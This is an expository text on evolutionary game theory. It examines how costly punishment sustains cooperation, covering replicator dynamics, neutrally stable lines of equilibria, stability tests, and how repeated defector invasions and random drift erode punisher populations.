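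Inside the triangle, all three strategies are present. No rest point lies there, because cooperators earn ky more than punishers wherever there are defectors. To find where the paths go, it helps to drop the factor y from the two replicator equations. This changes how fast the population moves along its path but leaves the path itself unchanged. The equation for punishers then contains only z:

dz/dτ = z[(p + k)z − c − k]

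where τ is the rescaled time. Punishers increase when their share is above 44.4% and decrease when it is below, whatever the proportions of cooperators and defectors. So a population that starts above 44.4% gains punishers until the defectors have gone. Below 40% defectors always increase and punishers always decrease, so the population goes to all-defect.

Between 40% and 44.4%, punishers decrease, and defectors may decrease as well. Everything depends on whether the defectors disappear before the share of punishers reaches 40%. In rescaled time, 1/z − 2.25 grows at rate c + k = 1.2 and x/z grows at rate k = 0.2, so along each path

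(1/z − 2.25)/(x/z)⁶ stays constant.

The path that ends at the threshold state, with 60% cooperators and 40% punishers, separates the two basins of attraction. Inserting that state gives the constant 0.022, so the boundary is

1/z = 2.25 + 0.022(x/z)⁶

The boundary between populations that end in full cooperation and those that end in full defection runs from 44.4% punishers on the side of the triangle without cooperators to 40% on the side without defectors. A population with 44% punishers recovers full cooperation if it has fewer than about 12% defectors. With 42% punishers, the limit is 1.4%. If all starting points in the triangle are equally likely, about 31% of populations end in full cooperation and the rest in full defection.

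The cost of punishing, k, moves this boundary but doesn't change the 40% threshold. A punisher incurs k only on meeting a defector. When defectors are rare, this seldom happens, so whether they spread depends on what they save by defecting and what they lose in fines. When defectors are common, punishers incur k often. With k = 0, the boundary would be level at 40% and the cooperative basin would cover 36% of the triangle. With k = 1, the rest point between defectors and punishers would be at 57%, but the threshold on the cooperator–punisher edge would still be 40%. A lower k therefore makes it easier to establish cooperation from a population with many defectors, but it doesn't lower the share of punishers needed to keep out the first few defectors.

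### Second-order free riders

A defector is a free rider who enjoys the benefits of cooperation without contributing. A cooperator who never punishes does contribute, but is a second-order free rider. Cooperators and punishers both gain when fines drive defectors out, but only punishers pay to impose the fines.

The replicator equations give the size of this advantage. The ratio of punishers to cooperators changes at the relative rate

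f_P − f_C = −ky

so it falls whenever defectors are present and never rises. Start with 20% cooperators, 30% defectors and 50% punishers. The defectors die out, and the population settles at about 33% cooperators and 67% punishers. Punishers have gained share overall, but there were 2.5 of them for each cooperator at the start and there are about 2.1 at the end. Both groups replaced defectors, and the cooperators grew faster.

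Sasaki and Uchida write that natural selection often eliminates punishers when non-punishing cooperators are present, but in the punisher game the strength of this selection is proportional to the share of defectors. A cooperator earns 0.06 more than a punisher when 30% of the population defects, 0.002 more when 1% does, and the same when nobody does. Defectors also die out when there are enough punishers, so a single invasion usually reduces the share of punishers only slightly. The punishers don't regain that share, however, because the population stays at its new position on the edge once the defectors have gone. The average payoff is b − c = 1 everywhere on the edge. A population with 41% punishers is therefore as well off as one with 100%, and its payoffs don't indicate how little protection against defectors it has left.

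### Public goods games with any number of players

The line of rest points also arises when people meet in groups rather than pairs. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) study the public goods game in groups of n players chosen at random from a large population, with contribution c and multiplier r. Each punisher contributes and also pays γ per defector in the group to fine that defector β.

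A contributor gets back rc/n of the contribution, so the net cost of contributing is c(1 − r/n). This is positive when r is below n. Each player has n − 1 partners in the group, and fines and punishing costs add up over them. The game therefore has the same replicator equations as the punisher game with these replacements:

| Punisher game | Public goods game |
|---|---|
| cost of cooperating, c | c(1 − r/n) |
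| fine, p | (n − 1)β |
| cost of punishing, k | (n − 1)γ |

The threshold c/p becomes

(n − r)c/(n(n − 1)β)

which is the value that Wang and colleagues derive from the eigenvalues on the edge. One of those is again zero. Their formula for the repelling mix of defectors and punishers also turns into (c + k)/(p + k) after the same replacements, which confirms the 44% above.

For example, Sasaki and Uchida use n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.03. The net cost of contributing is 0.4, and a defector surrounded by punishers loses 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the threshold is 0.4/2 = 20%. If both n and r doubled, the net cost would stay at 0.4 but the threshold would fall to about 9%, because each defector would face more punishers. This drop depends on every punisher fining every defector in the group in full. If punishers divided the punishing among themselves, a larger group would lower the threshold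 less.

Wang and colleagues add a feedback to this game by making the multiplier rise as more people contribute, as it might when a joint enterprise has economies of scale. The multiplier equals a baseline r₀ plus the share of contributors times a, the strength of the feedback. (They call this strength k, which here already stands for the cost of punishing.) The share is measured across the whole population for global feedback and within each player's own group for local feedback. They keep r₀ + a below n throughout.

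On the cooperator–punisher edge everyone contributes, so global feedback simply raises the multiplier to r₀ + a, and the threshold falls to (n − r₀ − a)c/(n(n − 1)β). A single defector is too small a part of the population to affect it. Local feedback has a larger effect because a defector lowers the multiplier of the group that he or she is in, and so loses part of the gain from defecting. The threshold is then

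[n(n − r₀) − (2n − 1)a]c/(n²(n − 1)β)

The following values are for n = 5, c = 1, r₀ = 2 and β = 0.1.

| Strength of feedback, a | Punishers needed with global feedback | Punishers needed with local feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible (150%) | impossible (150%) |
| 1.5 | 75% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | none |

In the last row, local feedback has made fines unnecessary. If all five members of a group contribute, the multiplier is 4 and each earns 4 − 1 = 3. A lone defector reduces the multiplier to 3.6 and earns only 3.6 × 4/5 = 2.88, so the whole edge is stable, including the corner without punishers. All-defect is also still stable, because a lone contributor has a multiplier of only 2.4 and gets back less than half of the contribution. Without punishers, cooperators spread only if they make up more than 81% of the population.

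Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback partly relieves the second-order free-rider problem. It does so by making punishers less necessary. Cooperators still earn γ(n − 1)y more than punishers at every state with defectors, and the two earn the same when there are no defectors. Feedback shifts the point on the edge where stability begins and can make the whole edge stable, but the zero eigenvalue remains.

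### Punishers in the snowdrift game

The line also appears in games where cooperation can survive without punishment. In *Costly punishment and cooperation in the evolutionary snowdrift game*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2011) let punishers give up α of their own payoff to reduce a defector's by β. A single well-mixed population then ends up with either cooperators and punishers or cooperators and defectors, depending on α, β, the game's cost-to-benefit ratio r and the initial shares. They find that a defector who enters a population of cooperators and punishers cannot survive if the punishers' share is above r/β.

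Scale the payoffs so that two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + r and the cooperator earns 1 − r. On the cooperator–punisher edge, a rare defector earns 1 + r − βz, where β is the fine and z is the fraction of punishers, and everyone else earns 1. The eigenvalues are therefore 0 and r − βz, and the second is negative when z > r/β. This is the same threshold as before, the gain from defecting divided by the fine.

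In the snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1, defecting against a cooperator gains 0.5, compared with 1 in the punisher game. A fine of 2.5 therefore gives a threshold of 0.5/2.5 = 20%, half the earlier threshold.

If defectors survive, selection brings the population to 1 − r cooperators and r defectors, which is two thirds and one third in this example. Punishers cannot invade that mix, since they would earn αr less than the cooperators, and the population returns to it after any small disturbance. If defectors die out, the final shares of cooperators and punishers depend on where the population started. So the mix with defectors is asymptotically stable, while the states without them, which have more cooperation, are neutrally stable. Similarly, in the punisher game, all-defect is asymptotically stable and the cooperative edge is neutrally stable. But losing punishment does less damage in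 the snowdrift game, where two thirds of the population still cooperates afterward.

Neither game allows all three strategies to coexist in the long run. The ratio of punishers to cooperators falls as long as there are defectors, so the population can't settle at a mix of all three strategies or cycle among such mixes. *Cooperative behavior in N-person evolutionary snowdrift games with punishment* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) also finds that the population ends with two strategies when snowdrift groups have more than two members.

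### Why the payoffs are equal

In each of these games, two strategies differ only in how they treat a third, which is absent. The mixtures in Torstensson's game form a line of rest points for the same reason.

Without defectors, cooperators and punishers take the same actions, so their payoffs are equal for every value of b, c, p and k. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, wins and losses are equal only for particular payoff values. Changing the fine or the cost of punishing moves the threshold or the basin boundary but leaves the line in place. The line disappears only if punishers act differently or receive different payoffs even when nobody defects, for instance because they bear a fixed cost for keeping watch.

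## How is stability decided when the linear test is inconclusive?

On the cooperator–punisher edge, one eigenvalue is always zero, so the linear test can show that a state is unstable but never that it is stable. In the punisher game, we can decide stability by comparing payoffs, but games with more complicated payoffs require an argument about the paths.

### The payoff test on the edge

When the share of punishers at an edge state, z*, is above the threshold c/p, defecting against the residents saves c but loses the larger amount pz* in fines. Any mutant who sometimes defects therefore earns less than the residents. A mutant who only cooperates or punishes earns b − c against both residents and other mutants, the same as residents do. Residents therefore never do worse than a rare mutant, so the state is an NSS, but because of the ties it is not an ESS. The punisher game is played in pairs,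 so the theorem on NSSs applies and every edge state above the threshold is Lyapunov stable. None is asymptotically stable, because each has other rest points arbitrarily close to it.

At the threshold, with 60% cooperators and 40% punishers, a defector earns the same against the residents as they earn among themselves, so the NSS test depends on payoffs against defectors. The state fails because the resident mixture earns −1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −1.08 against a defector, while a defector earns 0 against another defector.

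Zeeman's game shows that a state can fail this test and still be stable, so one also has to follow the paths. When punishers are at the 40% threshold and a small share y of the population defects, defectors earn 0.08y more than average and the share of punishers falls at rate 0.048y. This takes the population below the threshold, where defectors always increase. Starting from 59% cooperators, 1% defectors and 40% punishers, the defectors double in about 30 units of time and make up half of the population after about 52. A smaller invasion takes longer but ends the same way, so the threshold state is unstable.

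Cooney nevertheless classifies this state as neutrally stable, along with all others where x ≤ (p − c)/p, or at most 60% cooperators. Cooney's reason is that defectors there do not earn more than the average. This shows only that the state is a Nash equilibrium, which is necessary but not sufficient for stability. The condition should be x < (p − c)/p, which excludes this state.

### Villagers who share a resource

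*The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) models punishment in communities that share a fishery, forest or pasture. In the Maine lobster fishery, for example, fishers warn intruders and then destroy their equipment. In the model, n people each choose how much effort to put into harvesting. Defectors choose a high effort h, while cooperators and enforcers choose a low effort ℓ. Each enforcer also sanctions every defector, and each sanction reduces the enforcer's payoff by γ and the defector's by δ.

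Write R(y) for what a unit of effort yields, after the cost of labour, when a share y of the users defects. The payoffs in the notation of the punisher game are

f_C = ℓR(y)

f_D = hR(y) − δnz

f_P = ℓR(y) − γny

where z is the share of enforcers. The gain from defecting, (h − ℓ)R(y), takes the place of c, while δn and γn take the places of p and k.

Unlike c, this gain changes with the number of defectors. One of Sethi and Somanathan's numerical examples has ten users, δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Labour costs 35 per unit of effort, and a total effort X produces a harvest worth 68.4 ln(1 + X). Suppose ℓ is the effort that is best for the group and h is the effort that self-interested users would settle on. Each user then earns 1.24 if everyone holds back and 0.32 if nobody does. The gain from defecting is 1.56 when the others all hold back but only 0.18 when they all defect, because there is less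 left to take. Payoffs are therefore not linear in the shares, so the pairwise theorem on NSSs does not cover this game.

Sethi and Somanathan's Proposition 2 classifies the rest points. The all-defector state is asymptotically stable whatever the parameters. If δn > (h − ℓ)R(0), there is also an interval of stable states without defectors, namely those in which

z > (h − ℓ)R(0)/(δn)

Every path that starts close enough to one of these states converges to some state in the interval. No other rest point is stable. In the example, the threshold is 1.56/8, or about 20% enforcers. The inequality is strict, so the interval excludes the threshold itself.

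As in the punisher game, these states are stable because the defectors disappear before the share of enforcers falls very far. A far-sighted person who cared only about payoffs would never impose sanctions, since they lower the enforcer's own payoff and come only after the harm is done.

The threshold rises when sanctions weaken or when the resource becomes more valuable relative to labour. If each sanction did half as much harm, the example would need 39% enforcers, and a community with 30% would lose its protection before anyone had changed their behaviour. Restoring the old sanctions after cooperation had collapsed would not bring cooperation back, because the all-defector state is also stable. Sethi and Somanathan cite the oak forests of Kumaun in northern India, which villages had managed by custom. In 1925 the colonial government opened the forests to all residents, so villages could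 no longer sanction people who broke the custom, and five years of unprecedented deforestation followed.

### A triangle that paths cannot leave

The proof is hardest for the states above the threshold, where one eigenvalue is zero and the other is negative. It must show that a path starting near one of these states does not move far along the edge while the defectors die out. Sethi and Somanathan show this with a diagram that plots x horizontally and y vertically, so the edge is the bottom line.

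1. Close enough to the chosen state, enforcers stay above the threshold and defectors die out at no less than some fixed relative rate L. In symbols, dy/dt ≤ −Ly.
2. Cooperators do not decrease there. Their growth is also proportional to y, because nothing changes without defectors, so 0 ≤ dx/dt ≤ My for some number M. Cooperators can therefore gain at most M/L for each unit of defectors lost.
3. Now draw a small triangle whose base lies on the edge and contains the chosen state. Its left side is vertical. Its right side slopes down to the base and moves M/L to the right for each unit it descends.
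4. No path leaves through the left side, since x does not fall, and none crosses the sloping side, since paths descend at least as steeply as it does. The base consists of rest points. Any path that starts in the triangle therefore stays in it.

The triangle can be as small as one likes, which is what Lyapunov stability requires.

In the punisher game, near the state with 40% cooperators and 60% punishers, dx/dt is about 0.25y and dy/dt is about −0.5y, so cooperators gain roughly half a percentage point for each point of defectors that disappears. A triangle 1% high needs a base of only about 0.6%. The construction fails at the threshold, because the death rate of rare defectors falls to zero there and no positive L exists.

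It remains to show that paths settle somewhere. In two dimensions, Sethi and Somanathan argue from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded region approaches either a rest point or a closed cycle. A cycle has to enclose a rest point, and there is none with all three strategies present, because cooperators always earn more than enforcers while there are defectors. So there are no cycles, and every path that starts in one of the triangles converges to a rest point on its base. (The triangle also gives this more directly. Inside it x never falls and y never rises, so both must approach a limit.)

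The population converges to a state in the stable interval, but usually not the one it started near. Suppose a population has 40% cooperators and 60% punishers, and defectors replace 1% of each group. The population ends with 59.9% punishers. Proposition 2 guarantees that a small invasion causes only a small change, but not that the population returns to its original state. Sethi and Somanathan state in a footnote that these states are not asymptotically stable, then consider what happens when new defectors keep arriving.

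### Reduction to a centre manifold

When a rest point has some zero eigenvalues and no positive ones, the general method is to study the motion on its centre manifold. This is a curve or surface through the rest point, tangent to the directions in which the linear equation predicts neither growth nor decay. Paths that start on it stay on it, at least near the rest point. Deviations in the directions with negative eigenvalues shrink, so nearby paths approach the manifold exponentially fast. The rest point is therefore stable in the full system exactly when it is stable for the motion on the manifold.

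The method first separates the variables with zero eigenvalues from those with negative eigenvalues. It then expresses the second group as functions of the first, usually as the first few terms of a power series. Substituting these functions into the original equations leaves a smaller system, in which the terms dropped by the linear approximation determine stability.

In the punisher game, the edge is a centre manifold at every state above the threshold. It is tangent to the direction with eigenvalue zero and consists of rest points, so the reduced equation is dx/dt = 0 and the state is neutrally stable. The same calculation works for Sethi and Somanathan's game, because it needs smooth payoffs but not linear ones. At the threshold both eigenvalues are zero, so there is no contracting direction to remove and the method does not simplify the problem.

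The method also fails if one keeps the wrong variable, as *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does. Its model includes excluders, who pay to bar defectors from the common pool. For one particular cost of exclusion, the all-defector state has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of more excluders and a negative one in the direction of more cooperators. The paper writes the share of excluders as a function of the share of cooperators, finds that cooperators die out, and concludes that the state is stable. But the negative eigenvalue already implies that cooperators decline near this state, so their decline doesn't establish stability in the direction of more excluders.

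The correct reduction sets cooperators to zero and follows the excluders. With groups of five, a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and a monitoring cost of 0.1, the special case arises when excluding a defector costs 0.475. An excluder then earns 1.9z, where z is now the share of excluders, and a defector earns nothing, so

dz/dt = 1.9z²(1 − z)

This is positive for any share of excluders between 0 and 1. Starting from 1%, they reach half of the population after 54 units of time, so the all-defector state is unstable.

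### What a simulation can miss

Simulating the equations from a few starting points can mislead, because motion near a zero eigenvalue can be so slow that an unstable state looks stable. Cooney's plotted paths consist of 8,000 steps of 0.01, or 80 units of time. If a run of that length starts from the threshold state with 0.1% of the population switched from cooperators to defectors, the share of defectors rises only to about 0.15%. Defectors need about 185 units to reach half of the population.

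Numerical error can also make a neutral state look unstable. The simplest way to simulate a differential equation is to move in a straight line for a short time and then recalculate the direction. In rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1, the true paths are closed loops, but each straight step lands slightly outside the loop. With steps of 0.1, a small deviation from equal shares doubles about every 42 units of time. Shorter steps reduce the error without removing it. The errors accumulate because the dynamics near a neutral state don't correct them, as they would near a state with only negative eigenvalues.

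Simulations can still suggest what to prove. Sethi and Somanathan note that Proposition 2 explains what Robert Axelrod found in 1986 when he simulated a similar game about norms. A proof covers every starting point in a neighbourhood and all later times, and it shows which inequality the result depends on.

### Is the line stable as a set?

*Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games* (1993) notes that, for a broad class of dynamics, virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable as single states, and therefore studies sets of states. For the punisher game, this raises the question of whether the stable part of the edge is asymptotically stable as a set, even though its individual states are not.

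The definition in Schlag's (1994) *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result* requires the set to be closed, meaning that it contains its endpoints. It also requires every member to be stable, and every path that starts in some open neighbourhood of the set to converge to the set. A more common definition requires stability only of the set as a whole, not of each member.

The stable part of the edge contains every state with more than 40% punishers, so closing it adds the state with exactly 40%. The closed set meets neither definition. States with 39.9% punishers and no defectors are very close to it, but they are rest points and never move towards it. If a few defectors enter at such a state, the population moves to all-defect. Starting the set at 50% punishers instead would not make it asymptotically stable, because the state with 49.9% punishers and no defectors is also a rest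 point and stays outside the set.

Sethi and Somanathan use triangles to show that the set, without its endpoint, attracts an open region around it. But this region narrows to zero width as it approaches the threshold, so no fixed size of disturbance is safe for every member of the set.

The payoff test for sets fails at the same place. In a population with shares x, y and z, residents with a share z* of punishers have a payoff advantage over the average of

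y[(p + k)z − c − kz*]

Above the threshold, this is positive at all nearby states with defectors and zero at those without, as an evolutionarily stable set (ES set) requires. At z* = c/p, it is negative at some states arbitrarily close by, so the requirement fails there. The edge states tie with one another, so an ES set containing any of the cooperative states would have to extend past the threshold, as on other lines that consist only partly of NSSs. Hence no ES set contains any of these states. Only members of a minimal ES set withstand indirect invasions, so cooperators can in principle replace punishers by chance until defectors can enter.

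Balkenborg and Schlag (2001), in *Evolutionarily stable sets*, show that ES sets resist mutants more uniformly than their definition suggests. In the form that Schlag gives, a set is an ES set exactly when a single invasion barrier holds for all its members against all mutants. The barrier in the punisher game depends on where the population is. If defectors replace a share ε of the residents in proportion, the residents' mixture earns more than the defectors as long as

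ε < (pz* − c)/[(p + k)z*]

The following values compare this barrier with the largest invasion from which the population actually recovers, according to the basin boundary.

| Punishers before the invasion | Payoff barrier | Largest invasion that dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 56% |
| 60% | 31% | 26% |
| 50% | 19% | 12% |
| 45% | 10% | 4% |
| 41% | 2.3% | 0.24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

The values in both columns fall to zero, so no single barrier holds for the whole set. The basin limit is lower in the intermediate rows because the payoff comparison leaves out the share that punishers lose to cooperators during the invasion.

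A similar test exists for games between separate populations. Balkenborg (1994) introduced the strict equilibrium set in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability*. In such a set, any change of strategy by one player either lowers that player's payoff or leads to another member of the set. Balkenborg and Schlag (2007) prove in *On the Evolutionary Selection of Sets of Nash Equilibria* that, for a large class of dynamics, an asymptotically stable set of rest points must be a strict equilibrium set if each of its connected parts contains a combination of pure strategies.

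Suppose that two separate populations play the punisher game against each other and that everyone in both is a punisher. If one population switches to cooperating without punishing, it still earns 1, so any strict equilibrium set that contains the all-punisher combination must also contain the new one. The other population can then make the same switch without lowering its payoff, so the set must also contain the combination in which everyone cooperates without punishing. There, a player can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting, so no strict equilibrium set contains the all-punisher combination. The theorem does not cover the single population of the original game, but the same obstacle arises there, because a series of changes that don't lower payoffs leads to a state where defection earns more.

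A line of equilibria can be asymptotically stable as a set if it has no such unstable part. In the public goods game with local feedback of strength 2, a lone defector earns less than everyone else anywhere on the edge, even where there are no punishers. By continuity, defectors also earn less at every state close enough to the edge, so small invasions die out. The edge is closed and attracts nearby states, although the mix of cooperators and punishers along it is only neutrally stable. This cannot happen in the punisher game with a positive cost of cooperating, because the edge always ends in a population without punishers, which defectors can invade.

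## What do repeated small invasions do to neutrally stable cooperation?

Repeated small invasions wear down neutrally stable cooperation. Each time punishers drive out a group of defectors, their share of the population falls slightly relative to cooperators who don't punish, and selection doesn't reverse this change. After enough failed invasions, the next one succeeds. This is compatible with Lyapunov stability, which concerns a single disturbance. Huhh cites Young's 1993 objection that such definitions treat shocks as isolated events, whereas persistent shocks can accumulate until they push a population out of its basin of attraction.

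### The cost of one invasion

Suppose a population in the punisher game has no defectors and a share z of punishers, above the 40% threshold. Defectors then replace a small share e of both the cooperators and the punishers. The lasting loss of punishers follows in three steps.

1. Rare defectors die out at the rate pz − c, so t units of time after the invasion their share is about e·exp(−(pz − c)t). Added up over the whole invasion, this comes to e/(pz − c).
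2. The ratio of punishers to cooperators falls at the relative rate k times the share of defectors. Over the whole invasion, its logarithm therefore falls by ke/(pz − c).
3. When only punishers and cooperators are left, a small change in the logarithm of their ratio changes the share of punishers by z(1 − z) times as much.

The population therefore loses a share of punishers of about

k·e·z(1 − z)/(pz − c)

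If 70% of the population are punishers and defectors invade at 1%, the punishers' share ends up lower by 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.21/0.75 = 0.00056, or about 0.06 percentage points. Right after the invasion, the population has 69.3% punishers, 29.7% cooperators and 1% defectors. Once the defectors have gone, it has 69.94% punishers and 30.06% cooperators.

The loss is proportional to the cost of punishing, k, and to the size of the invasion. It grows as the share of punishers falls toward the threshold, because defectors then take longer to die out and punishers have to keep punishing for longer. A population of only punishers loses nothing, because it has no non-punishing cooperators to replace them.

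### From 70% to the threshold

If each invasion takes only a small step, the number needed to bring punishers from z₀ down to z₁ is the integral of one over the loss:

number of invasions ≈ [c ln(z₁/z₀) + (p − c) ln((1 − z₁)/(1 − z₀))]/(ke)

From 70% to 40%, the bracket is −0.560 + 1.040 = 0.480. Dividing by ke = 0.002 gives 240 invasions of 1% each.

| Punishers | Loss from a 1% invasion, in percentage points | Invasions left before the threshold |
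|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.014 | 938 |
| 70% | 0.056 | 240 |
| 60% | 0.096 | 101 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.40 | 6 |

More than half of the 240 invasions occur during the first ten percentage points of the decline, and only 25 occur during the last ten. Someone who watched only the first hundred invasions would see slow change and could easily overestimate how long the decline will last.

Dividing the invaders into smaller groups hardly helps. Invasions of 0.1% each do a tenth of the damage, so it takes 2,400 of them, but the invaders still add up to 2.4 times the size of the population. Lowering the cost of punishing, k, from 0.2 to 0.02 helps more, because the population could then withstand ten times as many invasions of the same size.

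The formula is an approximation for small invasions, and it is slightly too optimistic. Calculated from the exact paths of the replicator equation, the number is about 235. On those paths, a 1% invasion already succeeds when punishers are just above 42%, because it carries the population across the basin boundary. The defectors then spread until they replace everyone else.

### When the estimate applies

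The sum applies only if the invasions are separate. At 70% punishers, a 1% invasion shrinks to a hundredth of its size in about 6 units of time, but at 45% this takes 37. Invasions that arrive every 20 units are therefore separate at first but overlap later, as punishers decline. Defectors then accumulate, and the population may cross the basin boundary sooner than the sum predicts.

The newcomers must also all be defectors. At 70% punishers, one new punisher for every five or six new defectors would make up for the loss. Continuous mutation brings in punishers as well as defectors, so it can have a different effect.

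The closest published counterpart to this argument is Wolff's (2012) *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, which models groups of three playing a repeated public goods game. Players can punish each other, and those who are punished can retaliate. Conditional cooperators never punish, and they keep contributing as long as at least one other member contributed in the previous round. Punishers always contribute and punish anyone who doesn't, but once somebody retaliates against them, they behave like conditional cooperators. The two types earn the same when no others are present. Wolff finds that even a tiny mutation rate prevents punishers from maintaining full cooperation, because punishing lowers their payoff, which favours the conditional cooperators. The outcome is milder than in the punisher game because conditional cooperators can persist alongside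 defectors, so cooperation falls without disappearing.

A further condition is that everyone meets everyone else. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, placed players on a square lattice, where they interact with their neighbours and imitate those who do better. Cooperators and punishers form separate clusters with defectors between them. A cluster of cooperators therefore has no punishers to protect it, whereas in a mixed population punishers protect cooperators as much as they protect each other. If fines are high enough relative to the cost of imposing them, defectors replace the cooperators, and punishers then replace the defectors.

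On the lattice, a few defectors help punishers to displace the second-order free riders. Helbing and colleagues report that a small mutation rate greatly speeds up this displacement because it keeps producing defectors. Without defectors, cooperators and punishers earn the same and the boundaries between their clusters shift only by chance, so one type takes an extremely long time to replace the other. The erosion formula assumes that the population mixes freely, and its sign can be wrong when that assumption fails.

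### Random drift without defectors

In a finite population, the share of punishers can fall even if no defector appears. The Moran process is a standard model of such a population. At each step, one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. On the cooperator–punisher edge, all payoffs are equal, so every individual is equally likely to reproduce.

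If this goes on without mutation, the whole population eventually descends from a single individual. Since everyone has the same chance of being that ancestor, punishers take over with a probability equal to their current share. Traulsen and Hauert derive the result from the individual steps. Let φⱼ be the probability that j punishers in a population of N eventually take over. The next change is as likely to add a punisher as to remove one, so φⱼ is the average of φⱼ₋₁ and φⱼ₊₁. The probabilities therefore rise by equal amounts from φ₀ = 0 to φ_N = 1, which gives φⱼ = j/N.

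Cooperation becomes vulnerable when punishers fall to the 40% threshold, well before the last one has gone, and the same reasoning gives the chance of reaching that threshold. A population with 70% punishers is halfway between 40% and 100%, so it is equally likely to reach either level first. In the Moran process, reaching one of them takes about 0.27N generations on average, where a generation is N replacements. For 100 individuals, that is 27 generations.

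Reaching 100% protects the population only temporarily. If a single cooperator then appears among 100 individuals, its descendants have a 1 in 60 chance of growing to 60% of the population before dying out. If they do, the population reaches the threshold even though nobody has defected.

Invasions are a greater danger than drift in large populations, and a lesser one in small populations, because drift weakens as the population grows while the loss from an invasion of a given share stays the same. With a million individuals and 70% punishers, one generation of drift typically changes the share of punishers by about 0.065 percentage points, roughly as much as a 1% invasion. But drift goes in both directions and partly cancels out. After 240 generations, it has typically moved the share by about one percentage point, while 240 such invasions would have lowered it by 30.

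### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a game in which both processes occur. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt it and ran it for much longer. The game has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and vengefulness between 0 and 1, in steps of one seventh. In each round every agent has one opportunity to defect, with a random probability that any given other agent will see it. The agent defects if its boldness exceeds this probability. Defecting adds 3 to the agent's payoff and subtracts 1 from each other agent's. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness, which subtracts 2 from the punisher's payoff and 9 from the defector's.

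After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Six bits encode each strategy, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping.

When nobody is bold, nobody defects, so vengefulness has no effect on payoffs. These states resemble the cooperator–punisher edge and also have a threshold. With Axelrod's payoffs, a lone agent with boldness 1/7 does worse than the others only if their average vengefulness is above about a third.

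Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but Axelrod concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, and nobody shares that loss, so vengeful agents tend to do worse than those who let defections pass. Once vengefulness is low enough, bolder agents get higher payoffs.

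Their results differ from Axelrod's for a second version of the game, in which agents also punish those who see a defection and do nothing. Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations, and the norm took hold in all of them. In their longer runs, the norm was also nearly always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later.

Galan and Izquierdo attribute much of this to random drift. When defections are extremely rare, all agents often earn the same payoff, and vengefulness can drift down until it is too low to stop the next defectors. Selection also works against vengefulness when boldness is very low. Agents then defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, so those who fail to punish are also unlikely to be caught.

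Changing the mutation rate tests the explanation. When Galan and Izquierdo cut it to a tenth of its original value, so that a mutation occurred about once in eight generations, the norm collapsed much sooner. Fewer mutations meant longer periods without defections, so vengefulness could drift further before selection corrected it. They also raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. The norm then held in almost all runs, which lasted up to 200,000 generations, because more frequent defections exposed more of the agents who failed to punish.

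So occasional defections weaken the norm in the punisher game but strengthen it in Axelrod's second game, because non-punishers in that game lose payoff when somebody defects. This protection depends on severe penalties. When Galan and Izquierdo reduced the penalty for failing to punish and the payoff lost by imposing it to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly.

Five runs of 100 generations could not have revealed the long-run pattern. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an appendix on the mathematics of these simulations, explains that mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step. The proportion of time the game spends in each state in the long run therefore doesn't depend on where it starts. Without mutation, a population in which everyone has the same strategy would never change. But a short simulation mostly reflects its starting point, and even a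 few thousand generations may be short for a neutrally stable norm.

### The option to stay out

If drift and invasions eventually undo punishment, the long-run level of cooperation depends on whether the population can recover. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) compares a public goods game that everyone has to play with one that people can decline. Its main example uses the same numbers as the voluntary game described earlier, with groups of five, a multiplier of 3 and an income of 1 for those who stay out. The population has 100 members, and each punisher pays 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on a defector.

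An earlier model by Fowler had reached a similar result, but it assumed that people can punish cooperators for not punishing defectors even when there are no defectors to punish. Hauert and colleagues note that correcting such assumptions makes the replicator dynamics structurally unstable, so slight changes to the equations can alter the outcome. They therefore turned to finite populations, in which strategies with equal payoffs spread or decline by chance.

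Individuals imitate others, preferring those with higher payoffs, and occasionally switch to a random strategy. If these random switches are very rare, one strategy takes over the population before the next switch occurs. The population then moves between states in which everyone uses the same strategy, and one can calculate how much of the time it spends in each.

| Share of time in which everyone is a | Compulsory game | Voluntary game |
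|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 0% | 72% |
| Cooperator | 0% | 14% |
| Nonparticipant | – | 9% |
| Defector | 100% | 5% |

The compulsory game is the public goods version of the punisher game. Contributing has a net cost of 0.4, and a defector surrounded by punishers is fined 4. The punisher threshold is only 10%, so a population of punishers is neutrally stable by a wide margin under the replicator dynamics. But the finite population spends almost all its time defecting. In simulations with a mutation rate of 0.001, defectors took over in the long run even when everyone started as a punisher.

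The population leaves the punisher state through drift. A single cooperator among 100 punishers has a 1% chance of taking over, which is exactly the neutral value. Once cooperators have taken over, a single defector among them has an 8% chance of doing the same. The population is then very unlikely to return to punishers, because a lone punisher among defectors earns 1.6 less than they do, losing 0.4 by contributing and 1.2 by punishing four people. Punishers earn more than defectors only when they make up more than about 31% of the population.

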